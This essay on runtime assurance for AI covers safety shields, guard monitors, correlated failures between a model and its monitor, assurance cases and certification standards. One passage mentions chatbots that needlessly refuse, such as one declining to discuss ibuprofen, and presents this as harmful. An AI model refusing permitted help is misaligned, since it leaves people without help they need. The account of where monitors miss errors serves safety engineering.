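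One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres and take the level above 99, too close to overflowing.

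To find such limits, a program treats the problem as a game against the environment. It first marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state whatever the valve does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

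A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works with a model that nobody can retrain. But a shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the learner may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks.

The designers need correct limits on the flows, but they don't need to know how the tank's energy use depends on the water level, since the learner can discover that. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres a second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the total could reach 102. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the model permits.

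Later researchers have tried to build shields with less knowledge of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the shield learn how likely each change of state is, but the designers must still know which states exist and which changes are possible, and the environment must stay the same. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shielded learner can violate its specification if the model leaves out a possible change.

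*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns, without a complete model of the environment, to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Training in a simulated city was considerably safer with this shield than with one that checks one step at a time. The learned estimate can be wrong, so this result is experimental evidence of safety, not a guarantee like the one for the tank.

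### The case for assuring the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby use designs like these in a general argument for basing assurance on a conventionally built guard, which can be simple enough to understand. They prefer this to relying on the AI because nobody understands neural networks well enough to vouch for a very low failure rate. Checking is also easier than proving the AI safe in every possible circumstance, because the guard only has to check the circumstances that arise. And engineers don't have to verify the guard again whenever the AI changes.

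The argument works best when the guard can observe the world without AI. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can check whether it is inside, and ordinary guidance can steer it back.

A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them usually takes a neural network. If the guard relies on the driving system's own perception, it can't protect a pedestrian that system has missed. Detecting a pedestrian isn't enough either. The sensors on an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

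A radar-triggered emergency brake needs no neural network, but it brakes abruptly, sometimes for no reason, and addresses only forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. Only the shutdown system has to support the safety claim. In a car, a second AI built differently from the first could prevent most emergencies, and a conventional emergency system would handle the rest. It is not yet known whether such a system can detect every hazard without too many false alarms, so the argument is stronger for the aircraft than for the car.

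The insurer's checks differ in the same way. Comparing a quoted excess with the customer's schedule needs only a database lookup, but checking cover still needs a language model to read the customer's message.

### A monitor in a driving simulator

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for YOLOv4, a neural network used to detect pedestrians in camera images from the driving simulator CARLA. Whenever the network classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the specification required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object was in that range.

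The network failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures (93.5%) and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

In one detected failure, low sun dazzled the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area. In both failures the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the specification did not forbid this. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against such errors, but checking it requires the true label, which is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road.

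The 93.5% detection rate calls for caution. It is based on only 31 failures, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Yang and Wang also say they counted failures by logging breaches of the same property that the monitor checks. A correctly built monitor should catch almost all of those, so the figure partly measures whether the software works. It also doesn't show how many accidents a fallback prevented, because it counts only detections.

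Yang and Wang acknowledge that seeing no false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, a car might brake unnecessarily in one of every 28 ordinary runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor should improve safety without making the system less available. Few results come from real use. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

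### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a model gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 uses and its monitor misses 1% of unsafe outputs. The rate of undetected failures is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If the monitor instead misses 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, one in 5,000 replies is bad. An insurer that sends 2,000 replies a day would then send a bad one every two and a half days rather than every 50 days.

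Both results come from the same formula:

P(undetected failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the model fails).

It is easy to use the wrong miss rate in this formula. Suppose testers insert errors into good replies, and the monitor misses 1% of them. But a fifth of the model's own errors come from mistaking floods for burst pipes, and the monitor misses 96% of these because it misreads the messages in the same way. It misses 1% of the rest. Its miss rate on the model's real errors is

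0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 96% = 20%.

A model and its monitor are likely to fail together when they share training data. If neither has learned that "the beck came over the wall" describes a river flood, both will misread it. Shared sensors have a similar effect. The low sun in Yang and Wang's simulation would have dazzled any monitor that used the same camera.

Separate data and sensors don't fully solve the problem, because some inputs are hard for any system. Suppose one input in 500 is so ambiguous that the model and the monitor each get it wrong half the time, independently of each other, and neither makes any other mistakes. Each fails once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying those rates suggests that both fail together once in a million uses, but the true figure is

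1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco where a car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi. They doubt that any test set would have included such a case, and add that difficult cases like this don't become rarer as people consider more of them.

The fallback can fail too. If it fails in 1% of the cases the monitor catches, the combined failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 50,000. The model's own error rate also matters. If the model errs once in 10 uses, a monitor that misses 1% of errors lets through one bad output in 1,000.

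### Evidence that the monitor is independent

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can feasibly confirm independence for very low failure rates, for the same reason that testing can't confirm the rates themselves. But they think evidence can support modest confidence in independence or show that it is missing.

The most direct evidence comes from collecting the model's real errors and counting how many the monitor misses. But to show a miss rate below 1% for a model that errs once in 1,000 uses, someone has to grade about 300,000 outputs.

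A smaller sample can still show that the model and the monitor don't fail independently. If the monitor misses 1 of 100 inserted errors but 10 of 50 real ones, the inserted errors were clearly too easy to catch. Engineers can also shine a bright light into a camera, or rephrase customers' messages in local dialect, and see whether the model and the monitor fail together.

Records of how each component was built provide weaker evidence. Using different sensors, training data, labellers and suppliers removes particular causes of shared failure, but inputs that are hard for one component may still be hard for the others. A monitor with no learned parts and its own source of information is better. For example, the program that compares a quoted excess with the schedule doesn't use the customer's message, so it can't misread it.

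### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The insurer's main claim could be that, over the next year, at most one reply in 100,000 gives a customer wrong information about cover. The table shows how different kinds of evidence could support that claim.

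| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | What has to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the screening program | No reply passes if its translated claims conflict with the approved rules | Whether the rules match the policy, and whether the translation matches the conversation | Tests on real questions |
| Tested failure rates | The model errs at most once in 1,000 replies, and screening misses at most 1% of those errors | Whether the rates will stay the same | Monitoring plan |
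| Monitoring plan | Lasting changes raise an alarm | Errors before the alarm, and what to do after it | Screening and the fallback |
| Fallback to staff | A person handles every flagged reply, and all replies after an alarm | Errors that nobody flags, and mistakes by staff | Tests of the screening program and of staff |

When errors are rare, the monitoring plan is slow to detect a change in their rate. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and staff grade 200 a day, it would take weeks for a control chart to show that the error rate had doubled. The insurer would therefore also need to track a more frequent event, such as the screening program blocking a reply.

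Bloomfield and Rushby describe measurements like this as safety performance indicators, which test the smaller claims in an assurance case during operation. One such claim might be that a self-driving car stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If the car often comes closer, there is a fault in the car or in the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

Each extra piece of statistical evidence that the argument depends on can also reduce overall confidence. If the insurer has 95% confidence in its bound on the model's error rate and 95% in its bound on the miss rate, it can be sure of only 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

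The pieces of evidence must also be about the same system. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* warns that assurance methods often make incompatible assumptions about where a system will operate. If the insurer proves its screening program correct for this year's policy but tests the model on last year's questions, both results can be right without supporting the main claim. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a research agenda for connecting the methods directly. Tests would help set the thresholds for a Simplex monitor and verification would supply its safety constraints, but the researchers have not tested such a system.

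### Conversation has no clear safe state

A parked car can usually stay parked safely, but a chatbot that stops answering can cause harm. If a customer with a flooded cellar is told only "please ring our office" at midnight, she may not find out that her policy covers an emergency pump. A medical chatbot that refuses to discuss ibuprofen may leave someone in pain or lead her to take something more dangerous.

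It is also hard to say when a conversation is still recoverable. The Simplex rule for the car works because physics limits how far it can travel before the next check. Nothing comparable limits what a person might do after reading a sentence, and the chatbot can't make her forget it. A general rule against doing harm doesn't help either, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

A narrower task makes it easier to find a fallback. The insurer can pass a question to staff, which is fairly safe during office hours if enough people are working. A fallback for payments is easier still, because the insurer can usually hold a payment until someone has checked it. Runtime assurance may therefore suit some AI agents better than chatbots, as long as the agent's actions can wait for a check. This fallback is no longer available once the agent has deleted a file or sent an email.

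### What certifiers accept

Some industry standards already support guards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite ASTM F3269-17, for unmanned aircraft, which endorses using conventional components to check complex ones during operation. They also cite UL 4600, for autonomous products, which has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

Yang and Wang argue that a monitor like theirs fits ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. The standard lets engineers split a requirement at the strictest level, D, between independent components with lower ratings. They suggest pairing the AI with a monitor rated B. But the standard allows a split into B and B, C and A, or D and an unrated component. A monitor rated B would therefore be enough only if the AI also met level B, which is hard to achieve. An AI component with no rating would need a monitor rated D.

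The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for learned components in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

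ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It does not set a pass mark, so the developer or a regulator still has to decide which inputs matter and how much change the network should tolerate.

The US Food and Drug Administration focuses more on what happens after release. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance in use. Under separate guidance, manufacturers can get certain changes to a model authorised in advance if they specify how they will make and test them.

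Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It sets no numerical failure rate, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the insurer's chatbot.
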